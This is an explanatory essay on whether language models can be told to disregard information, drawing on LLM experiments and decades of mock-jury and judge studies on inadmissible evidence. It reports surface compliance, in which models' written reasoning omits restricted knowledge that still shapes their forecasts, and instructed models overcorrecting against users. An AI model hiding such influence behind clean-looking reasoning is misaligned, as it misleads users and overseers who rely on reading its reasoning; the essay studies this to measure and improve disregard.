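# Can a language model be instructed to disregard information it holds or has inferred?

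## What it means to disregard information, and how to measure it

To disregard a piece of information is to decide as one would have decided without it, while still having it. Courts ask this of jurors who have heard inadmissible evidence, which court rules forbid them to rely on. Companies and ordinary users now ask it of language models, the programs at the core of assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The usual method is to include an instruction in the text the model reads, such as "ignore the applicant's race" or "leave my illness out of this." Testing whether such an instruction works requires agreeing on what counts as success.

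Suppose a woman with multiple sclerosis tells her assistant about the diagnosis to get help with her medication. Months later, she asks it to rank four job offers by pay, prospects and interest, and to disregard her illness. The illness is then restricted information, meaning a fact that someone has told the decision-maker not to use. One of the jobs involves a lot of travel. The assistant ranks it last and gives the pay as the reason. That may have been the real reason, but we can't tell from the answer whether the assistant used her illness.

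The woman is invented, but her situation is common. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults about what they tell their assistants. One had mentioned that caregivers set things out in the morning. From then on, whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water before bed, it added a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even on evenings when no caregiver was there. But seven of the 12 were glad that the assistant remembered such facts, because they didn't have to repeat themselves, so deleting everything is not an obvious remedy. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 entries in the saved memories of ChatGPT users and found that users had not asked for 96% of them to be saved. Of the participants in that study, 35% had health information in memory.

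### Four things that "ignore it" can mean

The woman could be asking for any of four things. She might want the assistant to forget the diagnosis, so that it never comes up again. She might only want the assistant not to mention the diagnosis, perhaps because she plans to show the ranking to her father. She might want the assistant not to rely on the diagnosis, so that the illness counts neither for nor against any job. Or she might want the ranking she would have received if she had never told the assistant about the diagnosis.

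A model that doesn't rely on a fact when giving its reasons will often reach the same result as if it had never known the fact, but not always. Suppose the woman once said she was tired of commuting. A model that knows her diagnosis may interpret the remark as a sign of fatigue and rank the travelling job lower, whereas without the diagnosis it would have interpreted the remark as a complaint about trains. The illness is not among the model's reasons, but it has still changed the ranking, which "disregard" in the strict sense rules out.

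A model's success at withholding a fact is poor evidence that it can disregard that fact. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers instructed three models to answer as though their knowledge stopped at an earlier date. When a question asked directly for a later fact, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. When the later fact only affected the answer indirectly, they switched about 19.2% of the time. One indirect question, for example, asked for the year of the Tokyo Olympics, with knowledge supposedly ending in 2018. A model that disregarded the pandemic would say 2020, the scheduled year. The paper also reports much better results on indirect questions for models that reason at length before answering (about 70% for one of them), so the gap is not a fixed property of language models.

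Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, draws a legal version of this distinction, between directed forgetting, which "genuinely does seem hopeless", and directed disregarding, which does not. People cannot forget at will because trying to forget something fixes their attention on it, which psychologists call an ironic process. Disregarding a fact is a different task, and all legal rules presuppose that at least judges can do it. Sklansky defends jury instructions as imperfect but useful, and distinguishes working perfectly from working at all. For example, an instruction that halves the influence of a piece of evidence does a good deal, even though it doesn't remove that influence entirely.

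Courts also use two forms of instruction. An instruction to disregard tells jurors to ignore a piece of evidence altogether, while a limiting instruction lets them use it for one purpose but not another. The woman's request resembles a limiting instruction, because she still wants the assistant to take her illness into account when she asks about medication.

### Where a language model holds information

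Whether forgetting is even possible for a language model depends on where the information is. There are three places to consider.

The first is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) give the example of a model whose weights may lead it to assign "cat" a higher probability than "moon" after "The dog barked at the". Nobody can generally point to the numbers that hold a particular fact. The weights hold whatever the assistant has learned about multiple sclerosis in general, such as its symptoms and how people write about patients at work. They stay fixed while the model is in use, unless somebody trains it further, so an instruction typed into a conversation cannot make the model forget anything it learned in training.

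Information about this particular woman is more likely to be in the context window, the text that the model can read while it produces an answer. The window holds the conversation so far. It usually also holds a system prompt, standing instructions that the company or the user places ahead of the conversation, and any saved notes about the user that the software has fetched from storage. As the model processes this text, it computes activations, intermediate numbers that represent what the text contains. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) offers the rule of thumb, which it calls a slight oversimplification, that information from training exists in the weights and information from the input exists in the activations. Adding "ignore my illness" to the window gives the model one more sentence to process but doesn't remove the sentence about the illness. The company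 or the user can delete that sentence, but then they are withholding the information, and the model no longer has anything to disregard.

The remaining place is harder to locate because it holds conclusions that the model draws from other facts. One blind participant in the study by Taheri and colleagues could not recall ever telling ChatGPT about being blind, and supposed that it had "picked up on it" from uploaded transcripts. In such a case, the model connects clues in the context window using associations stored in its weights. The conclusion may exist only in the activations, where no user can see it, or it may be written down. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from four countries, of which about 21% contained personal health data, and found that the memory feature tended to condense passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic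 traits. The memory can therefore contain a diagnosis that the user never stated, and telling the assistant to forget what she said about her illness would not obviously cover that diagnosis.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it can sometimes reveal that restricted information influenced the answer. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) describes 48 chains of thought, each from a model that had first read a passage loosely related to the decision it had to make. All 48 used the passage to support a recommendation, and 25 did so after stating some limit on what the passage could show. In one, the model noted that the passage suggested a correlation, not a rule, then used the passage's favourable example to justify publishing a document after a single proofread. Nobody had told these models to ignore the passage, but a caveat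 in the reasoning evidently doesn't always weaken the influence of the information it qualifies.

Reading a model's reasoning is even less informative when the reasoning doesn't mention the restricted information. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instructed models to forecast events using only knowledge from before 2023, although the models had seen the outcomes in training. Among the models trained specifically for reasoning, 98.8% of the written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. The forecasts were still better than a model could have made without knowing the outcomes. This is surface compliance, in which a model never mentions the restricted information but is still influenced by it, and an observer who checks only the text will mistake it for disregard.

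### The ignorant counterpart

Detecting an influence that leaves no trace in the text requires a comparison. The natural one is with the ignorant counterpart, which is the same decision-maker given the same task and everything except the restricted information. Disregard is perfect when the two make the same decisions.

A juror can't both hear a confession and not hear it, so researchers have to compare people who heard it with people who didn't. With a language model, they can run the same model again on an edited text. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, did this with 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. They wrote each one in eight versions, covering two genders and four racial groups, for 520 prompts in all. They then wrote 65 more prompts with race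 and gender removed and "they" in place of "he" or "she". The answers to those 65 show what each model decides in each case when it isn't told the person's race or gender.

This kind of comparison also shows whether the information affects responses when nobody has restricted its use. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 responses from six models to everyday dilemmas, with and without a statement that the user was autistic. With the statement, the models more often advised avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance, so an instruction to ignore autism would have an effect to remove. If a fact makes no difference to begin with, an instruction to ignore it can appear completely successful.

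The counterpart is easiest to build when the information is in the context window, because the experimenter can delete it, along with the pronouns that would give it away. Nobody can simply delete a fact from the weights. Li and colleagues used questions that resolved after the models' training had ended, so the models didn't know the answers. Because these were different questions, they might have been harder, and the researchers ran further checks to rule that out. The counterpart is hardest to build for inferred conclusions, because preventing the inference means removing the clues, which may be facts that the decision-maker is allowed to use.

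### The share of influence removed

With the counterpart's decisions in hand, the success of an instruction becomes a matter of arithmetic:

$$\text{share of influence removed} = \frac{\text{effect without instruction} - \text{effect with instruction}}{\text{effect without instruction}}$$

Each effect is the difference between the model's decisions with the information and its decisions without it. Suppose a model screens grant applications, and the restricted information is that the applicant went to the same university as the director. Without that fact, the model approves 50% of applications. With the fact and no instruction, it approves 80%, so the effect is 30 percentage points. With the fact and an instruction to ignore it, the model approves 65%, so the effect is 15 points. The share removed is (30 − 15) / 30, or 50%, and the remaining half of the effect is the residual influence.

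We need the 50% baseline to tell how much of the information's influence the instruction removed. The 80% and 65% rates alone show only that the instruction lowered the approval rate by 15 points. That drop would be all of the influence if the model's approval rate without the information were 65%, but only a quarter of it if that rate were 20%.

The same scale accommodates instructions that go wrong:

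| Approval rate with the instruction | Effect that remains | Share removed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +40 points | −33% | Backfire |
| 80% | +30 points | 0% | No change |
| 65% | +15 points | 50% | Partial disregard |
| 50% | 0 points | 100% | Full disregard |
| 35% | −15 points | 150% | Overcorrection |

Backfire means that the instruction strengthens the influence it was supposed to remove. Overcorrection means that the decision-maker compensates so much that the information pushes the decision the opposite way. A share above 100% is therefore no better than one equally far below it. At 150%, the connection hurts the director's fellow alumni exactly as much as it helps them at 50%.

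Models can overcorrect. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 both sides of 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between flatmates over washing-up, and varied which side was labelled as the user's. Changing the label moved the model's preference towards the user's side by an average of 9.34 units on a log-odds scale. The shift would be zero if the model could not tell which side was the user's. When the model was told not to be biased in the user's favour, the shift became 5.94 units against the user, so the instruction removed about 164% of the original shift. The instruction to ignore race and gender may have backfired slightly in the study's smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose average bias in favour of women grew slightly in the grant-and-loan style of decision.

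Li and colleagues report a similar kind of figure for learned facts. They instructed models to use only older knowledge, which closed 48% of the gap between forecasts on questions whose outcomes appeared in the training data and forecasts on questions whose outcomes could not have appeared there.

An average can hide errors in individual cases, though. If knowing of an illness raises half of a model's ratings by ten points and lowers the other half by ten, the average effect is zero but every rating is wrong. Christian and Mazor found something similar. An instruction to ignore race and gender reduced the models' average bias between groups but did not eliminate it. Under the same instruction, the typical distance between GPT-4.1's answer to a case and its answer to the same case with race and gender removed grew from 3.85 units to 4.64. It grew to 9.24 when the instruction was to estimate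 what the model would have decided without knowing them. The formula gives shares of about −21% and −140% for these distances. Part of the growth was a general shift towards "yes", which favours no group but still moves answers away from what the model decides without the information. For an applicant with one application, the distance in her own case arguably matters more than the average.

The share of the effect removed also becomes erratic when the original effect is small. If a fact moves the approval rate only from 50% to 51%, an instruction that leaves it at 52% scores −100%, although the rate is just one percentage point higher than without the instruction. An instruction that removes half of a 30-point effect scores much better, at 50%, but the fact still changes the outcome for 15 applicants in every hundred.

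## What mock jurors and judges do when told to ignore evidence

Psychologists have been testing whether people can disregard evidence since the 1950s, mostly with mock trials. Volunteers read, watch or listen to an invented case and then give a verdict or award damages. Researchers randomly assign each volunteer one of several versions of the case. If the verdicts differ between versions by more than chance would explain, the cause must be whatever the researchers changed.

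A complete experiment needs three groups of mock jurors. The first never hears the inadmissible evidence and serves as the baseline. The second hears it, and nobody objects. The third hears it, and the judge tells them to disregard it. From the three conviction rates, we can calculate what share of the evidence's influence the instruction removed.

Researchers have often left out a comparison group. Sklansky points out that some compared instructed jurors only with jurors who had never heard the evidence, and not with jurors who heard it but were not told to ignore it. He likens this to giving a drug to people with an illness and comparing them only with people who never had it, which shows whether the cure is complete but not whether the drug helps. Most experimenters also collected verdicts from individuals without having them deliberate as real jurors do.

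### The insurance experiment, and how often instructions backfire

In one of the earliest studies, and still one of the most discouraging, mock juries awarded the most money when a judge told them to disregard the defendant's insurance. For the University of Chicago's jury project, adults eligible for jury service listened to a recording of an invented lawsuit over a car collision that had injured a passenger. Of the 30 mock juries, 28 found for the passenger. The average award was $33,000 when juries heard that the defendant had no insurance, $37,000 when they heard that the defendant was insured and no one objected, and $46,000 when the judge told them to disregard the insurance. Dale Broeder published these figures in 1959, and *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) recounts them.

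Against a baseline of $33,000, the insurance added $4,000 to the award without the instruction and $13,000 with it. The share of the effect removed is (4 − 13) / 4, or −225%. That percentage is not very reliable, because $4,000 is a small effect to divide by and because the baseline juries had heard that the defendant had no insurance, which may have made them more lenient. The increase after the instruction doesn't depend on the baseline, since instructed juries awarded $9,000 more on average than juries that heard the same fact without the instruction. But if the 30 juries were split evenly, each group had only ten, and a single jury awarding $90,000 more than it otherwise would have could produce the whole difference.

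Later experiments had more mixed results. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Steblay, Hosch, Culhane and McWethy statistically pooled the results of 48 of them, with 8,474 participants in all. They found that inadmissible evidence reliably affects verdicts and that an instruction to ignore it "does not effectively eliminate" the effect (quoted in Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024, *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*). That conclusion would hold whether the instruction removed nine-tenths of the effect or none of it. The effect sizes in the meta-analysis ranged from small to large, according to Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*

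Sklansky briefly summarizes 33 published studies of instructions to mock jurors. Judging by those summaries, about half found that the instruction worked at least partly, or for some jurors, or under some conditions. About a third found that it failed. Five found that it backfired, including the Chicago experiment. In another of the five, mock jurors were told to disregard a police officer's testimony because his stakeout "did not legally extend to anything" he had observed about the defendant. Jurors who then gave the testimony more weight may have been confused by that explanation.

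Instructions to ignore evidence do sometimes backfire, but this is a minority result even among published studies, and Sklansky notes that researchers have almost never replicated the specific findings on his list. A lawyer who stays silent for fear of drawing attention to a piece of evidence is guarding against the less likely problem, because an instruction to ignore it is more likely to have too little effect than to backfire.

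### A confession on a wiretap

Engel and colleagues recruited 1,432 people in the United States and asked them to imagine serving on a jury. The defendant, Jason Wells, was accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. Participants listened to about five minutes of evidence, with six points against him and six in his favour. The case was deliberately ambiguous so that new evidence could move the verdict in either direction.

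Some participants also learned of a wiretap, made without a judge's authorisation, on which Wells admitted taking the money. Some of these then heard one of four instructions:

- The plain admonition told them that the evidence was inadmissible and that they must disregard it.
- The "neutralize" wording acknowledged that this is difficult and asked them to make an effort to keep the evidence from biasing their judgment.
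- The "normative" wording explained that the wiretap had violated the defendant's constitutional rights.
- The "incentive" version offered 50 cents for reaching the same verdict as the majority of jurors who had not heard the inadmissible evidence.

The last of these could hardly be used in a real court, but it comes closest to asking jurors to disregard evidence in the strict sense, because it pays them to work out what jurors who were never given the evidence decided.

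Engel and colleagues report their results as odds. Among jurors who heard nothing about a wiretap, the odds of a guilty verdict were 1.28, meaning 1.28 guilty votes for every vote of not guilty. The wiretap multiplied those odds by 12.52, to about 16. This multiplier is called an odds ratio, and it is easy to misread as saying that jurors were twelve times as likely to convict. They could not have been, since more than half were already convicting. To get the conviction rate, we divide the odds by one plus the odds:

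$$\frac{1.28}{1 + 1.28} = 56.1\% \qquad\qquad \frac{16}{1 + 16} = 94.1\%$$

The wiretap therefore raised the conviction rate by 38 percentage points. After the plain admonition the odds were 3.63 times the baseline, or about 4.65, which is a conviction rate of 82.3%. The share removed is then

$$\frac{94.1 - 82.3}{94.1 - 56.1} = \frac{11.8}{38.0} \approx 31\%$$

The same calculation for the other instructions gives these results:

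| What jurors heard | Odds of a guilty verdict | Conviction rate | Share removed (percentage points) | Share removed (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wiretap | 1.28 | 56.1% | – | – |
| Wiretap, no instruction | 16.0 | 94.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Wiretap, "normative" | 4.74 | 82.6% | 30% | 48% |
| Wiretap, plain admonition | 4.65 | 82.3% | 31% | 49% |
| Wiretap, "incentive" | 3.07 | 75.4% | 49% | 65% |
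| Wiretap, "neutralize" | 2.96 | 74.7% | 51% | 67% |

All four instructions lowered the odds of conviction by a statistically significant amount, but the odds remained significantly higher than among jurors who never heard the wiretap. Judging by these results, a plain instruction to disregard information removes about a third of its effect, and a better instruction removes half.

The last column shows the same results on a different scale. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and on that scale two changes are equal if they multiply the odds by the same factor. The plain admonition took the odds from 16 down to 4.65, dividing them by 3.4. To get from there to the baseline of 1.28, we would have to divide by another 3.6. The admonition therefore covered about half the distance:

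$$1 - \frac{\ln 3.63}{\ln 12.52} = 1 - \frac{1.29}{2.53} \approx 49\%$$

The shares are larger in log-odds because a percentage point near 0% or 100% is a bigger change on that scale than one near 50%. Percentage points measure how many more defendants jurors would convict, which is what matters to the defendants, while log-odds are more useful for comparing cases that start from different conviction rates. Anyone who reports that an instruction removed "half the effect" should say which scale they are using, because here the plain admonition removed under a third of the effect in percentage points and nearly half in log-odds.

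These figures are approximate for two reasons. First, Engel and colleagues recruited participants for the baseline, the wiretap without an instruction and the wiretap with instructions in three separate waves, so they did not randomly assign people across all the conditions. They also balanced the later waves, but not the first, between Democrats and Republicans. Second, at a conviction rate of 94% in a group of about 88 people, only about five voted to acquit. If three more had done so, the odds of conviction would have fallen from 16 to about 10, and the log-odds shares would have fallen too.

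### Evidence that had no effect to remove

Engel and colleagues originally planned to study prior convictions, not wiretaps. American courts usually keep prior convictions from juries for fear that jurors will assume someone who committed a crime before probably did so again. The researchers expected a strong effect and tested five versions of the evidence. In one, a co-worker mentioned that Wells had been convicted of trying to break into an apartment. In others, a police officer listed three property crimes, or a witness described an earlier theft at the same workplace. The conviction rate ranged from about 47% to 61% across the five versions, against 56% with no such evidence, and none of the differences was significant.

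The working paper says that learning of a criminal record "does not stack the odds" against a defendant. In the journal version, *Who is afraid of the pink elephant?*, Engel, Golder and Rahal (2026) say only that they "failed to show" a bias. That is the safer statement because, with about 80 people in each version of the experiment, the study could have missed a modest effect.

The instructions had little to correct here, and one of them may have overcorrected. Jurors who heard about the attempted break-in and then the "neutralize" wording convicted at a rate of about 40%, compared with 56% for jurors who had not heard about it. The difference is no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Engel and colleagues made, so it is only weak evidence of overcorrection. Still, the same wording worked best against the wiretap, and an instruction strong enough to help with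 damaging evidence could plausibly overcorrect when the evidence is harmless.

Sandberg and colleagues ran into the same problem. Their invented defendant had shot a man in a bar fight and pleaded self-defence, and the inadmissible evidence was again an old conviction. In a first study, all 322 participants heard about the conviction and the judge's instruction to disregard it. The researchers then added four further aids in all sixteen possible combinations, from none to all four. Only the full package made a significant difference, with acquittals rising from about 48% to 60%. A second study, with 624 new participants, included all three of the usual versions and added a fourth with the package:

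| What jurors heard | Conviction rate |
|---|---|
| No prior conviction | 43.5% |
| Prior conviction, no objection | 44.7% |
| Prior conviction, instruction to disregard | 46.5% |
| Prior conviction, instruction and all four aids | 37.2% |

The conviction raised guilty verdicts by only 1.2 points, which is well within chance, so the instruction had almost no effect to remove. The result therefore can't support Sandberg and colleagues' conclusion that judges' instructions don't protect defendants. The shares the formula gives, −150% for the instruction and 625% for the package, are meaningless for the same reason. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence's lack of effect could explain the instruction's apparent failure, but they still count the result as consistent with decades of earlier failures.

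It is also uncertain whether the package succeeded. It lowered convictions compared with the instruction alone, but the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction (p = 0.049, against 0.098 on the usual two-tailed test). The conviction rate also fell about six percentage points below the rate among jurors who had never heard of the earlier crime. One of the aids was a closing speech in which the defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had raised an old conviction because its case was weak. That could have made jurors more doubtful of the prosecution in general, rather than helping them disregard the conviction.

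In an experiment at the London School of Economics that Cornish and Sealy published in 1973, mock jurors were more likely to convict if they learned that the defendant had a prior conviction for a similar offence. An instruction to disregard the conviction removed the effect completely. Sklansky found that later authors often misreported this result, writing that the instruction had helped only slightly or not at all. Their belief that such instructions never work seems to have changed how they remembered the evidence against it.

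### Judges

Legal training might help people disregard evidence. Judges understand why the rules exclude certain evidence, and they often have to set aside things they have seen, because in a trial without a jury the same judge rules on the evidence and gives the verdict. Wistrich and colleagues tested 265 sitting judges at five US judicial conferences. Each judge worked through several short cases on paper. For each case, some judges received a version without the inadmissible information, while others saw the information and then had to disregard it. In most of the cases, the second group first ruled on whether the information was admissible, and the figures below cover only the judges who ruled that it was not.

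| What the judges had to ignore | What they decided | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $175,000 demand made in settlement talks | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| A $10 million demand made in settlement talks | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| A plaintiff's private talk with his lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| The sexual history of a woman reporting an assault | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
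| An injured plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts a defendant revealed under a promise not to use them | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What the police found in a car search | Found grounds for the search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| A confession taken after the suspect asked for a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The judges failed to disregard the information in the first six rows, to varying degrees. The difference for the fraud convictions was only marginally significant. In the settlement rows, a few very large awards make the average effect look bigger than it was for a typical judge. The median award fell from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1 million after the high one.

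Judges perhaps failed most clearly when told to ignore a taped private conversation between a plaintiff and his lawyer. The plaintiff claimed that a film studio had promised him over breakfast that he would get a producer's credit, but on the tape he admitted that he had been too nervous to ask for it. Judges who ruled that the conversation was privileged, and so inadmissible, were still about half as likely to find for him as judges who had never heard it.

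In the last two rows, by contrast, the information had little effect on judges' decisions. In one case, the police had searched a car without a warrant and found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a gun used in a murder. Judges had to decide whether the officer had good enough grounds before the search, and knowing what was in the car made almost no difference to their rulings. The confession result is more striking because the confession included a detail the police had not told the suspect, that the robber had thrown away his mask and gun outside the shop. All but one of 54 judges excluded the confession, and those who excluded it were only three percentage points more likely to convict than judges who knew nothing of it.

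We shouldn't read these as perfect scores. Wistrich and colleagues calculate that their samples would very probably have detected a true difference of 30 points, but would have detected a 10-point difference at most about a quarter of the time. It is also easier to acquit a man in a hypothetical case than to release a real defendant who the judge believes committed an armed robbery. Wistrich and colleagues tentatively suggest that judges did better where a higher court was likely to review the decision, but seven cases are too few to confirm this.

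The experiment also lacks one of the three usual versions, in which judges are assigned to hear the evidence as admissible, so we can't properly work out what share of the influence the judges removed. The judges who chose to admit the evidence are a crude substitute. Of the 12 who let in the privileged conversation, 25% found for the plaintiff, and of the 13 who let in the sexual history, 7.7% convicted. If we take those figures as the effect of the evidence when it is admitted, ruling it out removed about 14% of its influence in the first case and 30% in the second. The comparison isn't fair, because these judges presumably found the evidence more relevant than their colleagues did, but it doesn't suggest that judges did much better than Engel and colleagues' jurors. Landsman and Rakos, who ran the one earlier experiment on judges that Wistrich and colleagues found, also reported in 1994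 that inadmissible evidence affected judges and ordinary adults to a similar degree.

### Whether instructions work well enough

Sklansky thinks most of this research addresses the wrong question. Witnesses misremember, lawyers differ in skill, and jurors misunderstand the law, so jury trials produce errors anyway. He argues that an instruction is good enough if relying on it doesn't add appreciably to those errors. He doesn't say how large an appreciable addition would be, but we can apply his standard to the numbers above.

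In Engel and colleagues' study, the conviction rate among mock jurors given the plain admonition was 26 percentage points higher than among those who had never heard the wiretap. In a jury of twelve, about ten people would lean towards guilt before deliberation instead of about seven. The case was ambiguous by design, and the same influence would change fewer verdicts in a clearer one. If the odds of conviction after the admonition were always 3.63 times the baseline, a conviction rate of 10% would rise to 29%, but one of 90% would rise only to 97%. An instruction might therefore be good enough for the many cases in which the admissible evidence points firmly to guilt and still fail in close cases, where a defendant most needs it.

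These extra convictions may not be errors of fact, though, because a recorded confession is good evidence of guilt. The law excludes an illegal wiretap mainly to discourage the police from making one. Sklansky argues that a rule can serve this purpose too without working perfectly, as long as it greatly reduces the value of the evidence, but the instructions did not do that here. The wiretap raised the conviction rate by 38 percentage points without an instruction and by 26 after the plain admonition, so an officer who skipped the warrant would keep more than two-thirds of the benefit. Even the best wording left about half. Attorney-client privilege likewise exists so that people can speak frankly to their lawyers, and a client who learned that a privileged conversation had cut the chance of winning from 56% to 29%, even after the judge had ruled it out, would have good reason to say less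 next time.

By the same standard, the judges who excluded the robber's confession did well enough, and so did the London jurors. Sklansky's argument therefore holds for some kinds of evidence and fails for others. This is close to what he claims, since he doesn't ask courts to trust instructions everywhere. American courts already don't trust them in some cases. When two people are tried together and one has confessed, the Supreme Court will not rely on an instruction to stop jurors from using the confession against the other. Courts also generally deal with illegally obtained evidence at a pretrial hearing, so the jury never hears it.

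## Why people fail to disregard evidence, and what helps them

A juror who convicts because of a confession the judge has excluded may have tried and failed to ignore it, or may never have tried. Sandberg and colleagues call the difference irrelevant in legal practice, since the instruction fails to protect the defendant either way. But the difference matters for writing a better instruction, because a good reason for ignoring the confession might change the mind of a juror who wants to use it but does little for one who is already trying to ignore it.

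Psychologists have offered four main explanations for why jurors fail to disregard evidence. Ironic processes and the story model imply that jurors cannot fully disregard it, while reactance and plain unwillingness imply that they will not.

### Ironic processes

Wistrich and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who were told not to think of a white bear thought of one more than once a minute. Trying to suppress the thought also made it come to mind more often in a later session, when the students were free to think of the bear.

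Daniel Wegner, the psychologist behind that experiment, explained the result in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994). Suppressing a thought involves two mental processes. One takes effort and directs attention to other things. The other runs in the background and checks whether the thought has come back, which requires keeping the thought easy to recall. The checking usually helps, but *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (Wegner, 2009) describes how stress, time pressure or distraction makes people more likely to make the error they are trying to avoid.

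Jurors have to follow a judge's long instructions and two lawyers' arguments at once. If ironic processes explain why jurors fail to disregard evidence, they should fail most when they have the most to keep track of, and the judge's reason for excluding the evidence should make little difference.

There is only weak evidence that suppressing a thought makes it occur more often, either during suppression or afterwards. The meta-analysis *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* found only a small to moderate rebound after people stop suppressing a thought. *Ironic effects of thought suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) reports that earlier meta-analyses had largely failed to find an increase during suppression, perhaps because it happens only under mental load. PsyPost's *Rethinking thought suppression* describes newer research in which people who practised suppressing thoughts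 of negative events recalled them less, with no rebound.

A bigger problem is that these experiments measure how often people think of something, not whether it affects their decisions. A juror could keep thinking of the confession and still acquit. Sandberg and colleagues cite a study in which people under heavier mental load responded more to inadmissible evidence, but it used a Stroop task, in which people name the colours of printed words and can be distracted by the words' meanings. This task can show that the evidence is on a juror's mind, but not that it decides the verdict.

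### Reactance

Reactance is the urge to resist an order that seems to restrict one's freedom. In one experiment that Wistrich and colleagues describe, people who supported a position largely reversed themselves when told they had "no choice" but to agree with it. A juror who feels entitled to weigh all the evidence might react the same way to a judge who forbids some of it. If so, a firm order to disregard evidence should be less effective than a mild one, and less effective than a ruling against the evidence with no order to disregard it.

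Sharon Wolf and David Montgomery found in 1977 that mock jurors ignored police testimony the judge had ruled inadmissible, unless the judge went on to admonish them. Jurors who received a firm admonition also reported a greater desire to consider the testimony, according to *When Objections Backfire*.

Reactance therefore plausibly explains why some instructions backfire. It doesn't explain why most instructions that fail merely have too little effect, and some results go against it. In a 2008 study that Sklansky lists, jurors followed an elaborate instruction to disregard police testimony, while a separate group did not follow a minimal one.

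### The story model

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the psychologists Reid Hastie and Nancy Pennington developed the story model of how juries reason. On this account, jurors build a story of what happened instead of weighing each piece of evidence separately, and the story then affects how they interpret everything else.

Suppose a man accused of stealing from his employer paid off a large debt the week after the money disappeared. Jurors who have heard his confession will probably take the payment as a sign of guilt, while jurors who haven't may think nothing of it. If the judge then excludes the confession, the jurors who heard it can sincerely set it aside and still find the payment suspicious.

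If this is the main problem, an instruction should work better when it comes quickly, before jurors have used the evidence to interpret anything else. The evidence should also still somewhat influence people who don't want to use it. An experiment by Jonathan Golding and Jerry Hauselt, published in 1994 and recounted by Wistrich and colleagues, comes close to testing this. Participants rated how nice a teaching assistant was, from 1 to 10. Some had first heard something unpleasant about her from someone secretly working with the researchers.

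| What participants heard | Average rating | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unpleasant | 9.33 | – |
| The unpleasant story | 6.58 | 0% |
| The story, then "I probably shouldn't have told you" | 6.71 | 5% |
| The story, then a correction that it was about someone else | 8.09 | 55% |

The correction worked far better than the plea of indiscretion, but it left 45% of the effect in place. Unwillingness to disregard the information can't easily explain the rest, because nobody has a reason to hold one person's behaviour against another, though some participants may not have believed the correction.

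In 1975, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, then told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly. The researchers later revealed that the scores meant nothing and that all the notes were invented, which made the correction harder to disbelieve. Students who had received good scores still expected to do well at a real version of the task. One had decided that she was good at it because she enjoyed Sylvia Plath's poetry, and she kept believing this after learning that her score was meaningless.

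Sklansky thinks instructions to disregard evidence might still work even if the story model is right. Jurors revise their stories as new evidence comes in, so they may be able to remove evidence as well as add it. They also have to decide what counts as evidence, and they already leave out irrelevant things they see in court, such as the furniture. This is a fair reply to the claim that jurors can't remove a confession from the story at all. But the teaching assistant's ratings suggest that people can remove a piece of information and still keep some of the beliefs it led them to form.

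### Jurors who want to use the evidence

The simplest explanation is that jurors want to reach the right verdict and think the evidence will help. Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers tested this in 1997 with a weak case against a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a neighbour. Among students who read only the weak evidence, 24% voted to convict. When the judge also admitted a recorded phone call in which the man incriminated himself, 79% did.

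Two other groups read about the call and the judge's instruction to disregard it. When the judge's reason was that the police had no warrant, 55% convicted, so the instruction removed about 44% of the call's effect. When the reason was that the recording was barely audible, 24% convicted, the same share as among students who never read about the call.

Ironic processes can't explain that difference, since both groups had to avoid thinking about the same thing. Reactance can't explain it either, unless one reason provoked more of it than the other. The result also shows that people can undo the effect of damning evidence on their verdicts after they have taken it in. It doesn't quite show that they can disregard good evidence, because an inaudible tape proves very little, and jurors who gave it only the weight it deserved would also have ended up near 24%.

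In *Intentionally Biased*, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) began with hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an answer to overestimate how many others would have known it. Earlier researchers had assumed that their participants were trying to ignore the answer but couldn't. Dietvorst and Simonsohn ran four studies to test that assumption.

Study 1 reused a question about a historical conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Participants said whether knowing the correct answer would help them predict what uninformed people would choose. According to Chicago Booth Review's *You Can't Ignore What You Already Know* (2019), 73% thought it would. On most questions, knowing the answer does help somewhat, because people choose the right answer more often than chance.

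Study 2 applied the same idea to the curse of knowledge, which is informed people's difficulty in predicting the judgements of uninformed people. In the original experiment, students received private information about companies' earnings and made judgements that depended on forecasts by people who lacked it. Dietvorst and Simonsohn described two fictional people, one of whom knew more about the company, and asked participants which would better predict the uninformed forecasts. Again, about 70% of participants thought the extra information would help.

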